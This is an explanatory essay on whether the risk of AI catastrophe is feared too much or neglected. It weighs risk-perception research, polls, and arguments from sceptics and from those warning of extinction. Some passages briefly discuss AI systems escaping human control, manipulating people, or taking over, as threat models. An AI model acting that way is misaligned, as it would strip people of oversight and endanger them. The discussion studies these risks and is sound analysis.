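# Whether AI catastrophe is feared too much or neglected

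## What is in dispute

AI catastrophe is harm from artificial intelligence on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. It could come from people who use AI systems as weapons, or from systems that humans can no longer control. No such catastrophe has happened. Many who study the danger consider it a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome that would do very great harm, while others think it is too likely to be called that.

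People disagree about how likely AI catastrophe is and about whether the reaction to it is proportionate. One side holds that the public, and perhaps the experts too, fear it more than the evidence warrants. The other holds that nearly everyone, governments above all, gives it too little thought and money. Both sides find some support in the same half-century of research into how people judge risk.

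The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) that people facing a possible disaster tend towards "panic and utter neglect", and he wanted them to count what they lose from precautions as well as from inaction. In a later New Republic article prompted by Hurricane Sandy, also titled *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he described how one can give way to the other. People who remember officials exaggerating a past danger dismiss the next warning, as some residents of New Orleans did before Hurricane Katrina. They also believe they are luckier than others and dislike thinking about the worst, and their complacency spreads to the people around them. Once a bad outcome stirs strong emotion, though, they focus on the outcome and ignore its probability, so a society can swing from neglect to panic even when the odds haven't changed.

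### The two claims

Those who think the fear is exaggerated argue that people overrate AI catastrophe because it is new and dreaded. Psychologists who ask people to rate many hazards find two dimensions behind the answers, called dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk combines gut fear, fatal and catastrophic consequences, and lack of control. Unknown risk combines newness, delayed effects, and poor knowledge among scientists and the people exposed. AI catastrophe could plausibly score high on both.

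*Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2003) describes how people with strong emotions react to how bad an outcome is and pay little attention to how likely it is. Public fear can then far exceed the harm multiplied by its probability. Sunstein was writing about terrorism, but the same mechanism may lead people to fear AI catastrophe too much. Human extinction is worse than any terrorist attack, so the mechanism should inflate fear of it even more, provided that the thought of extinction stirs strong emotion. Those who think the risk is neglected doubt that it does.

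Those who think AI catastrophe is neglected argue that people underrate it because it is rare, abstract and has never happened. Their argument relies on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, made the argument in a book chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, using floods as his first example. People refuse flood insurance even when it is subsidized to far below its fair price. They seem to see no need to prepare for losses greater than those from the largest flood they have recently lived through. Dams and levees can raise the average yearly damage, because they prevent small floods, people then relax their precautions, and the rare big flood does much more harm. The chapter argues that people may similarly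 underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced an extinction event.

Jonathan Wiener, another legal scholar, argues that the failing is also political. Societies that overuse a shared pasture or fishery can learn from the experience and organise to stop, but they cannot learn this way from rare catastrophes. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) gave that name to the resulting misperception and mismanagement. He listed three causes in a talk at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (CSER, *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*). People overlook risks they cannot recall an example of (the "unavailability heuristic"), their concern goes numb as the number of victims grows, and the law deters too little because the disaster might leave no working courts to punish anyone or hear lawsuits.

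The availability heuristic, however, can support either side. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky cites, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various causes of death occur. People greatly overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. A follow-up by Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic counted reports of deaths in two newspapers and found that the errors tracked the coverage closely, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. So people can overestimate a rare hazard that is often in the news and overlook one that nobody has seen. AI catastrophe has no past cases, but it has been the subject of films for decades and of much news in 2026. The heuristic alone does not establish whether the lack of past cases or the films and news have more effect on how easily it comes to mind.

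### Four things called perception

People on both sides speak of how the public "perceives" AI catastrophe, and they use the word for at least four different things.

Judged probability is how likely a person thinks an AI catastrophe is. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. One respondent may mean 2% by "moderate" and another 40%.

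Felt worry is how much the prospect troubles someone. The same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of American adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. A person can be very concerned about an event they think is unlikely, as many people are about a house fire.

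Priority is how the issue ranks against others. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series asks Americans, without offering a list, what they think is the most important problem facing the country. In a 2026 reading, 1% gave an answer that Gallup files under the advancement of computers and technology, a category that covers much more than catastrophe. This is compatible with Quinnipiac's 73%, because people answering Quinnipiac could worry about AI along with everything else, while those answering Gallup had to choose. Someone can therefore cite the 73% to argue that the public is in a panic, or the 1% to argue that it is indifferent.

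The wording of a question about priority matters a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on the subject. The survey measured separately how probable people thought an existential catastrophe was if AI development continued unimpeded, how confident they were in that judgment, and whether they thought the risk should be a global priority. After the event, 96% agreed that it should. But a person can call any number of things a global priority without ranking them, and the audience for such a talk is not representative of the general public. The survey is more useful for showing that the measures do not always change together. The median probability rose from 50% to 70%, but the people whose estimates rose most were only somewhat more likely to become more confident (a correlation of 0.29).

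Finally, neglect can mean that people, firms and states put too little money or effort into prevention. This sense matters most to those who want more prevention. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. Their case doesn't depend on special concern for people in the distant future or on how frightened anyone is. Effort also includes research. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh, a former economics professor, said that the risks of human extinction are rising, named advanced AI as one technology that may add to them, and complained that economists neglect the topic.

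Californians' response to earthquakes shows that people can worry about a risk without spending money to protect themselves against it. The head of the California Earthquake Authority, which sells earthquake insurance, said that 57% of the state's voters feared an impending earthquake but only about 10% of Californians were insured against one, according to Insurance Journal's *Californians' Biggest Disaster Fear* (2011). The gap persisted. PPIC's *Are Californians Prepared for the Next Natural Disaster?* (2019) found that six in ten adults were very or somewhat worried about injury, damage or serious disruption to their household from a disaster of some kind. Some years later, after a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Humboldt County, The Press Democrat's *Earthquake policyholders scarce despite quake risk* still put the insured share at 10%.

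A state can behave in the same way, with ministers who speak gravely about a danger while the budget includes no money for it. Both claims about AI catastrophe could therefore be true, since the public might fear it more than its probability warrants even if governments spend less on it than they should, given that probability.

However, the Californian figures alone do not show that anyone is making a mistake, because calling the 10% too low requires knowing what the right figure would be. The Earthquake Authority believes that people go without cover largely because they cannot afford it. A homeowner who has compared the premium with the likely loss and decided against the policy is not neglecting the risk.

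### The missing benchmark

"Too much" and "too little" compare what people think or do with what they ought to think or do, so each needs a benchmark. For many hazards the benchmark is a recorded frequency. Insurers count car crashes, and flood records for rivers go back generations. Lichtenstein and colleagues could use death counts to measure how wrong their subjects were. The subjects judged that accidents kill as many people as disease does, when disease killed about sixteen times as many.

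People who say terrorism is feared too much can support the charge with numbers. *Overblown*, a New Republic review of a book by the political scientist John Mueller, compares the fear that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001 with the number of deaths. Since the 1960s, international terrorism had killed about as many Americans as lightning had, or as accidents caused by deer. If an attack as large as September 11 came every three months for five years, an American's chance of dying in one would be 0.02%. By these figures, a person who thinks terrorism is a leading threat to their own life is plainly mistaken. But someone who fears a nuclear bomb in a suitcase will answer that the record leaves out the one attack that matters, and at that point the argument begins to resemble the one about AI.

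No AI catastrophe has occurred, so there is no observed frequency from which to estimate the risk. A clean record is some evidence of safety, but very weak evidence when the record is short. If the chance of catastrophe were the same every year, *p*, the chance of getting through ten years unharmed would be (1 − *p*)^10, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 0.26. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore rule out only annual risks above roughly one in four, at the usual 95% standard. The assumption of a constant chance is also a poor one, because AI systems change greatly from year to year. An extinction could never appear in the record, because nobody would survive to record it.

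Whether the public worries too much or too little about AI catastrophe depends mostly on how likely one is, which is unknown. If AI had a one in a thousand chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive this century, the expected toll would be eight million deaths; at one in a million, it would be eight thousand. A level of worry that is absurd at the lower probability may be far too low at the higher one. Thoughtful people's estimates differ by at least that much, so they can look at the same poll and disagree about which way the public errs.

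Knowing the probability of an AI catastrophe would settle only the first of the four senses of perception. People would still disagree about how much fear a 1% chance of disaster warrants. Whether AI should rank higher among public problems depends on how bad the other problems are. How much to spend depends on what the money can achieve. A large risk may justify little spending beyond research if nobody knows how to reduce it, and a small risk may justify a good deal if it is cheap to reduce.

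The remaining evidence is indirect. Researchers can ask whether AI resembles hazards whose frequency is known and which the public misjudges. They can also run experiments with odds fixed in advance, or study how societies treated earlier dangers that had not yet struck. All of this evidence concerns how people judge danger, and whether it also shows anything about the danger from AI itself is a separate question.

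### Where the two views part

Seven points divide the two views.

1. Where AI falls on the scales of dread and unfamiliarity. The claim of exaggeration needs people to place AI near the hazards they are known to fear too much, and they may not.
2. How much weight people give to rare disasters. In experiments they sometimes give an unlikely outcome too much influence on a choice and sometimes too little, and it matters whether they read the odds or learned them from their own encounters. Nobody can have learned about AI catastrophe by living through one.
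3. What distance in time, abstractness and diffuse victims do to concern. If these dampen it strongly, they might cancel out the effect of dread.
4. Whether dread leads to preparation. Pandemics frightened people long before COVID-19, and what governments did with the warning is a test of whether fear of a disaster produces readiness for it.
5. Which way governments err. Some legal scholars see states that regulate in a panic, others see states that treat small chances of disaster as zero.
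6. What the public and the experts now think about AI catastrophe, and what anyone does about it. High worry along with low priority and low spending would suit both views, each on its own measure.
7. Whether evidence of bias can show that estimates of the risk are too high or too low. Each side would like to explain the other's belief by psychology, and an explanation of why people believe something may leave open whether they are right.

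## The case that fear of AI catastrophe is inflated

People who think the public fears AI catastrophe too much tend to argue on two levels. They give technical reasons for thinking the danger small, and they give a psychological explanation of why so many people think otherwise. The psychological argument runs:

1. People overrate hazards that are new, dreaded and beyond their control, and fear them more than the likely harm warrants.
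2. AI catastrophe is a hazard of this kind.
3. Concern about AI catastrophe is therefore probably larger than the risk.

Most of the evidence that people overrate such hazards comes from dangers with a record to check their fears against. Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002) gave shark attacks, nuclear power and terrorism as examples of risks that can worry ordinary people far more than they worry experts. Defenders of the public reply that people reasonably care about things a death count leaves out, such as whether they chose the risk and who bears it. Sunstein granted that this is partly true but doubted that it explains most of the disagreement.

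AI seems to belong with these hazards because it is new, most people have no say in how companies build it, and the worst outcome is that everyone dies. But people's own ratings might place it elsewhere.

Drawing this conclusion is like an insurer discounting a claim before inspecting the damage because the customer habitually exaggerates. The insurer is usually right to do so, but this time the house may really have burned down, and the insurer can't tell from the customer's habits whether it did.

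### Who argues this

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading AI researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Four other researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, disagreed in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. They called the superintelligence that threatens humanity a well-known Hollywood plotline and compared the reasoning behind the alarm to Pascal's wager, which holds that one should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the probability stops mattering, and the four researchers thought that talk of extinction has the same effect.

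They also had technical reasons for thinking extinction very unlikely. To operate without people, an AI would need fully automated mines, power stations, chip factories and shipping, and people would have many chances to notice and intervene before all of that was built. They accepted that AI could cause extinction and wanted some research on the risk to continue, but they objected to ranking it with nuclear war. The comparison with Pascal does not apply, though, to someone who uses finite numbers and thinks the probability is sizeable.

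*Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, a post on an internet forum, places fear of AI doom in a tradition that includes the Book of Revelation, the Norse Ragnarok, and later alarms over cloning and early computers. The post argues that such stories appeal to a bias towards bad news that once helped our ancestors survive. It also likens some believers to people with paranoid or obsessive disorders, but offers no clinical evidence. The historical comparison is the stronger part of the argument, since so many predicted ends of the world have not happened. One commenter replied that societies do collapse, as Rome and the Maya did, and that AI could do terrible damage well short of extinction.

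Fiction is a poor explanation of why some people who build AI believe it could cause a catastrophe, though it might explain why the public finds the idea familiar. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch, the computer scientist Andrew Ng offered a social explanation. Ng had seen people make mild statements about the dangers of AI, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist. Some then felt obliged to stay consistent with what they had said in public. Ng added that alarm can also be profitable, because a technology that could destroy the world sounds valuable to investors, and companies that train large models can use the supposed danger to press for rules that burden their competitors, including those who release their models openly.

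Ng conceded that a particular person's motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance should matter most. One can also accuse people who dismiss the risk of self-interest. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, pointed out that AI researchers and executives have careers, funding and stock options that depend on unobstructed development, and compared them to tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe. He also cited optimism bias, the tendency to think that bad things are less likely to happen to oneself than to others.

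Roman Yampolskiy opposes the sceptics and compares them to climate change deniers, but he has collected more of their arguments than most of them have. His survey lists over thirty objections, along with labels such as "technopanic" and "Terminator-like fantasies". Most of the objections are about AI or priorities rather than the psychology of fear. Sceptics say that superintelligence is impossible or centuries away, that people could switch a dangerous system off, or that other problems matter more. These arguments help the sceptics' case, because people are more justified in asking why others fear a danger if they have independent grounds for thinking it small.

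Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, said that doomsday scenarios need a long series of events and that a failure at any point would prevent the disaster. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.7^5, or about 17%, though a good storyteller can make it seem much more likely. Yampolskiy answers that disaster could come about in many ways, including someone building a dangerous AI on purpose, so an unlikely step in one scenario does not rule out the others.

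*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) suggests that much of the dispute is technical. The analysis used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including Yann LeCun. LeCun shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and is one of the best-known people to call catastrophic AI risks overstated. He argued that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, that people will have AI assistants to filter out manipulation by other AIs, and that new techniques spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

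Koçak and colleagues compared this with an interview in which Yampolskiy said that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed about what AI can do now, and both considered extinction unacceptable. They differed over how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Disagreement about existential risk across the podcast also came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. So LeCun can conclude that the risk is overstated without claiming that anyone is biased. However, the study covers only the reasons people stated, while Ng's claim concerns why they came to hold those views.

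### How fear crowds out the odds

Probability neglect gives the argument a mechanism that researchers can test. People who show it may know the correct probability of a catastrophe and still react almost as they would to a much higher one. This differs from the availability heuristic, which leads people to misjudge the probability itself, for example by thinking killer machines are likely because they have watched too many films about them.

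*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) reported the best-known experiment. People were asked to imagine that they were due to take part in a study that might involve something unpleasant, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. Some were told they might face a $20 penalty, and others a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock. The stated chance was 1% for some people and 99% for others.

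The median person offered $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid an electric shock, the median offers were $7 and $10. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) calculated in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that people would pay only 1.43 times as much to avoid a shock that was 99 times as likely. If avoiding a near-certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, or a little more to a cautious person. The median offer was about seventy times that. People can overreact to small chances even without strong emotion, since the median offer to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 was five times the expected loss of 20 cents.

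Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that emotion changes the decision weight, the influence a possible outcome has on a choice. In their account, when an outcome stirs strong feeling, people still respond to its probability, but they react sharply when the chance rises from zero or from nearly certain to certain, and much less to changes in between. A 1% chance of something dreadful can then influence a choice nearly as much as a far larger chance would.

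Sunstein tried the idea on a more realistic risk, arsenic in drinking water. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk of one in a million or, in other groups, one in 100,000. Some read only that the risk was of cancer. Others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful and ate away at the internal organs. Sunstein and Zeckhauser later reported the same experiment at Harvard Law School. These were the average offers:

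| School and cancer risk | Plain description | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 | $133 |
| Chicago, 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 |
| Harvard, 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $211 |
| Harvard, 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |

At Chicago, a tenfold increase in risk raised the average offer by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the vivid one. Sunstein had predicted a difference in that direction, but it was not statistically significant. The Harvard results fit the prediction much better, because the vivid description almost erased the effect of the higher risk, but the groups were tiny, one with only 13 students. Offers at both schools rose far less than tenfold, even with the plain description.

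Sunstein and Zeckhauser attribute the pattern to frightening images, which hold people's attention so strongly that they give little or no weight to the probability of the harm. Telling people that the risk is only a tenth as large as they thought then does little to calm them, and they will give up too much to eliminate it. Officials feel the same fear and also respond to frightened voters, so they are especially likely to overreact when they can take credit for acting.

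The evidence for the theory is mixed. In their 2001 paper, Rottenstreich and Hsee also asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star. When either prize was certain, 35% preferred the kiss, and when either had only a 1% chance, 70% did. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 7,218 people and found a slight difference in the opposite direction, with 51% preferring the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. They did not repeat the shock experiment, but their result is a good reason to distrust small studies of emotion and odds, including the arsenic experiments.

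In *Valuing Money and Things*, McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) found that people's valuations generally respond less to probability when the outcome isn't monetary, and they doubted that emotion was the cause. It is easy to take 1% of a $20 penalty because the penalty is already a number, unlike a shock or most other things that aren't money.

Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) tested this in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*. They first asked 40 students how much they would pay to avoid each of twelve drug side effects, such as insomnia and memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs that had different side effects with different probabilities. They also chose between pairs of lotteries with the same probabilities, in which the possible losses were the sums they had named for those side effects. A student who weighed outcomes and odds the same way in both tasks would have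 made matching choices, but on average the students' choices differed 46% of the time. In another of their studies, people gave less attention to the probabilities when choosing between drugs than when choosing between lotteries.

Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, repeated the comparison with 82 students and showed half of them the money value next to each side effect. This had no effect on the difference between drugs and lotteries, which suggests that a lack of numbers had not caused it. Many more students' choices fitted the minimax rule with the drugs than with the lotteries. This rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad and ignores how likely that outcome is.

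The Basel experiments are stronger evidence for probability neglect than the shock and arsenic studies because they compare choices made by the same person. But the participants were students choosing between imaginary drugs, and none of them had to judge a danger to all of humanity.

### Why extinction should trigger it

A story in which machines kill everyone is easy to picture, partly because of films. Sunstein thought that people worry more about a disaster they can easily picture, even when it is no more likely. He cited a finding that people will pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes, which would also cover terrorism. Someone who follows the minimax rule, choosing the option with the least bad worst case, will also put preventing extinction ahead of preventing any lesser harm, however unlikely extinction is.

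Anger may add to the effect. Sunstein described experiments by Peter Sandman and colleagues on two sources of radiation: nuclear waste and radon, a naturally occurring gas that seeps into basements. When the risks were identical, people found the waste much more threatening and were more willing to act against it. The gap in their responses was almost as large as the one produced by a 4,000-fold difference in risk. AI is more like the waste, because if it causes a catastrophe, companies will have created the danger and imposed it on everyone else.

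Reassurance may not reduce fear much. Sunstein cited studies in which discussing an unlikely risk made people more concerned, even though they mostly heard trustworthy assurances that it was tiny. In an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi, people given one alarming and one comforting account of a danger gave more weight to the alarming one, whether it came from industry or government. People who follow the AI debate hear both kinds of account all the time.

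Polls that measure worry could be particularly misleading. In a study of risky investments that Sunstein described, the odds of a loss affected how much people would pay for an investment but had little effect on how worried they felt. If the same is true of worry about AI, the 73% of Americans who told Quinnipiac they were concerned might have given much the same answers whether they put the chance of disaster at 1% or 30%.

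These experiments fit AI less well than they first seem to, however. Their participants were usually told the odds, whereas nobody knows the odds of AI catastrophe. Sunstein himself allowed that people who cannot assign a probability might do well to focus on the worst case. Many who fear AI also think the chance is large. Before the Harvard talk described earlier, the median listener already put the probability of existential catastrophe at 50%. Someone who believes that and is frightened is not neglecting probability. If the estimate is far too high, something else must explain it, perhaps fiction, news coverage or the rewards that Ng describes.

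People can also neglect probability by treating a real risk as zero. Sunstein described insurance experiments in which people would pay little or nothing to cover a risk below some threshold, but far more than the expected cost of a risk above it. In another study, 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt after reading that the chance of dying on a single car trip was 0.00000025. Emotion may push AI catastrophe above the threshold for some people but not for others, so some of the public could be exaggerating the risk while others ignore it.

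### What misplaced fear costs

Fear is unpleasant, and Sunstein counts it as a harm in its own right. He argues that governments should reduce even unjustified fear when the benefits of doing so exceed the costs. But fear can do more harm through the precautions it leads people to take.

The standard example is what Americans did after September 11, 2001. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, argued that many people drove instead of flying, although driving about 12 miles carries the same risk of death as a nonstop flight. Compared with a year earlier, traffic on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the country's long-distance driving, was 1% higher in the first eight months of 2001 and 5.2% higher in the last three. Fatal crashes exceeded their 1996–2000 average in every month from October 2001 to September 2002.

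To estimate the toll, Gigerenzer took that five-year average and added nine fatal crashes a month, because 2001 was already slightly above average before the attacks. The twelve months after the attacks had 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that is about 1,595 deaths, six times the 256 passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. Gigerenzer stressed that the figure was an estimate and that a study of this kind cannot rule out every other explanation.

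Other researchers dispute the size of the effect and its cause. In *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, Su, Tran and colleagues reanalysed the data behind Gigerenzer's earlier estimate of 353 extra deaths in the first three months. They found no significant increase in miles driven or traffic deaths, but they did find a regional effect on driving, which they linked to stress among people who lived near the attacks. The University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004) reports that 1,018 more people died on the roads in those three months than earlier trends predicted. But the largest increase was on local roads, which people don't use as a substitute for flying. Fear may still have caused some of these deaths by making people drive worse. The figure of 1,595 is therefore a weak basis for saying how many people died because they avoided flying.

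The Madrid train bombings of March 2004 had a different aftermath. Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months, Gigerenzer noted, but road traffic and fatal highway accidents fell too. Avoiding trains caused no extra deaths there because people did not switch to something more dangerous. Gigerenzer suggested that this was because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism.

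The harm from misplaced fear of AI depends on what people do because of it. Richards and colleagues expect such fear to draw attention away from harms that AI already does or soon could do, including mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. Governments and researchers can work on only so many problems at once. Some precautions could also do damage directly. Rules against releasing AI models openly might help to prevent a rogue system, but they could make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Ng makes a similar complaint about companies that lobby for burdens on their competitors.

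Driving was a bad precaution because flying was much safer, but nobody has comparable risk figures for AI. Concern about extinction also need not displace other concerns, because some measures address both. Richards and colleagues themselves support one such measure, keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

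## The case that AI catastrophe is neglected

People who think the world neglects AI catastrophe compare it to a flood rather than to shark attacks or terrorism. When a river has stayed within its banks for fifty years, people build houses beside it, even though it could still flood. People usually learn to take a danger seriously because it has hurt somebody, and nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe.

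### The largest flood anyone remembers

In Yudkowsky's flood example, people take the worst flood they remember as the limit of what can happen. By the same reasoning, people would expect future AI harms to resemble the frauds and faulty answers they have already heard about, which society has survived.

Humanity may have come close to extinction around 73,000 BCE, when, Yudkowsky noted, perhaps only a few thousand people survived the eruption of the Toba supervolcano. Nobody had yet invented writing, so the event left no memory. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019), which draws on the journalist Bryan Walsh, argues that people judge danger by remembered feeling and have no such memories of an existential disaster. If so, the experiments on dread may not apply to extinction. The law students who offered money to avoid a gruesome cancer had probably never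 had one, but most people know someone who has had cancer, while nobody knows anyone who died in an extinction.

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter covers other habits of thought that could lead people to underrate the risk. People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. If seven independent disasters each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%. People also tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. If seven independent events are each 90% likely, the chance of all seven is only about 48%. Shermer complained that a doomsday story with many steps sounds likelier than it is, and the same is true of a reassuring story with many steps, such as one in which a company's AI stays safe only if five separate precautions all work.

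People also tend to judge a technology by a single good or bad feeling about it. Melissa Finucane and colleagues told people about the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. Those who came to see larger benefits also judged the risks to be smaller, though they had learned nothing about the risks. Yudkowsky's own attitude to AI followed this pattern. He expected larger benefits from AI than from any other technology, and he felt no anxiety about it until he had studied it in detail.

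Experts can be overconfident too. When the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that a fission chain reaction could be used to build a bomb, Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!", because he thought the possibility too remote to investigate. In one experiment on causes of death, people who put the odds that they were right at a million to one or higher were wrong 10% of the time. Confident claims that AI cannot cause extinction therefore deserve less trust than the speaker's confidence suggests, and so do confident predictions that it will. Yudkowsky once gave a 90% chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, most likely in 2018, and later called this estimate "complete gibberish".

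When he wrote the chapter, nobody had done experiments on the psychology of existential risk, as he acknowledged. He extrapolated his claims about extinction from studies of floods, causes of death and students' missed deadlines.

### Films and headlines

However, people can picture an AI catastrophe without remembering one, because they have seen them in films. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), who extended Yudkowsky's list of biases in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, accept that availability bias could make people either overestimate or underestimate the risk. Someone who has just watched a film in which killer robots destroy the world might overestimate it, and so might someone who keeps reading predictions of doom, since people tend to believe what they hear repeatedly.

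Yudkowsky complained that journalists bring up the *Terminator* films almost as if they were a historical precedent. But he doubted that films make people act, partly because somebody in them usually saves the world. Wiener wrote in a 2005 book review that Hollywood's asteroid strikes and other disasters make such events "seem silly to the public". Yudkowsky also noted, only as a personal observation, that people who would be appalled by a plan to destroy Paris can discuss the end of humanity calmly, as though it belonged to myth.

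The limited survey evidence suggests that films alone did not persuade many people. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* cites two studies in which a slight majority thought humanity would not go extinct, and most of the others expected it to last at least another 500 years. Those studies were done before AI was in the news every day. By September 2026, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, so news coverage may have persuaded people whom films had not.

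Vivid stories can also draw attention to the wrong precautions. In an experiment that Yudkowsky described, business students about to travel to Bangkok were asked how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, they offered $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for cover on both flights and $7.44 for cover on the entire trip. The broadest policy was worth the most, but it was the hardest to picture. People might similarly overrate the danger of a robot uprising and neglect other AI disasters, seeing little point in general safeguards that would help against many of them.

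The comparison with floods is also weak because people stop talking about floods in dry years but hear about AI constantly, and their errors about how common different causes of death are closely follow newspaper coverage. One reply is that most news about AI isn't about catastrophe. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that if the news concentrates on one kind of mishap, such as biased algorithms, people may take it as typical of what can go wrong. More coverage could then make the worst outcomes seem less likely.

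Another reply is that people can know about a danger and still not prepare for it. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, describes how people tend to prepare too little beforehand and overreact afterwards. It cites a finding that building owners place less importance on earthquake protection than engineers do, even though earthquakes are a well-known danger.

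People may also fail to act because nobody around them is acting. Yudkowsky recounted experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which smoke came from under a door. Of the people who were alone in the room, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who were with two of the experimenters' accomplices, who ignored it. Each person tries to appear calm while looking to the others to learn whether there is an emergency.

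Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, described something similar among academics. In *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, he recalled that in 2018 it was very hard to get them to acknowledge the risk because they were afraid of looking weird. He thought this had eased somewhat after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. This is one person's recollection, and Ng saw people praised for expressing alarm. Fear of looking weird is also a better explanation for researchers in 2018 than for the public in 2026, who can see from polls that others are worried.

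### The tragedy of the uncommons

Wiener's theory starts from a problem that societies often solve. Each herder on a shared pasture gains by adding another animal, but all of them bear the damage, so the herd can grow until the grass is gone. In the 2005 review, Wiener pointed out that many communities avoid this because signals of scarcity, such as rising prices, give them time to respond. Countries have also done this globally, by agreeing to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But a rare catastrophe may give no signal until it is too late to respond. Wiener was already using the phrase "tragedy of the uncommons" in 2005 for the dangers in *Catastrophe*, a book by the judge Richard Posner.

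One reason AI catastrophe is neglected is the unavailability heuristic. People don't demand protection from a disaster they have never seen, so politicians have little reason to offer it. Even people who believe in the danger respond less strongly because of mass numbing. Empathy tends to focus on a single victim, so the prospect of a billion deaths may not move people much more than a far smaller toll would.

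Underdeterrence affects the people who create the danger. The law discourages recklessness by threatening punishment or damages after the harm is done. Suppose a company could earn an extra $1 billion by releasing an AI system early, but doing so would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people. At $1.5 million per life, which Wiener suggested as a possible global average, the expected harm is $12 trillion. Yet the company can expect to pay no damages, because the disaster would leave nobody to sue. The problem would be milder if some people survived, but it would remain, since no company could pay for tens of millions of deaths.

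Compulsory insurance could in principle charge companies for the risk in advance. If insurance were voluntary, they might buy too little. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of insurance for the most advanced AI, cites research showing that people buy less cover against catastrophic losses than standard economic theory predicts. Some of them know the average risk but believe their own is lower.

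The prospect of dying along with everyone else might deter an AI company's staff, perhaps more than any fine would, but only if they believe that their own system could kill them. Even then, a purely selfish executive would weigh the profit against their own death and ignore the other eight billion that matter to society.

Wiener concluded that these dangers justify precaution because societies cannot wait for an existential catastrophe to happen and then learn from it. Many advocates of precaution argue instead from uncertainty, saying that governments should act against a possible disaster even when nobody can say how likely it is. People can often reduce uncertainty by trying something, watching what happens and correcting their mistakes, and Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, recommended this approach for many ordinary risks. For example, regulators can review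 a rule every five or ten years, or let a new drug reach more patients in stages. Wiener thought societies could also learn from regional disasters.

Wiener's argument does not depend on whether anyone can put a number on the risk. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, rejected the appeal to uncertainty, arguing that people who have to choose must act as if they had a probability in mind, as a pedestrian does when deciding whether to cross a road. Even if that is right, Wiener's argument still holds, because there would be no second attempt after extinction, even one whose probability was known to be exactly 1%.

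For AI, the argument depends on whether small failures will come first and whether people will learn from them. If AI accidents range from small to large, developers and governments might learn from them as the aviation industry learns from crashes. If the first serious failure is a system that people can no longer correct, they won't have that chance. Wiener's case for acting early is much stronger in the second situation.

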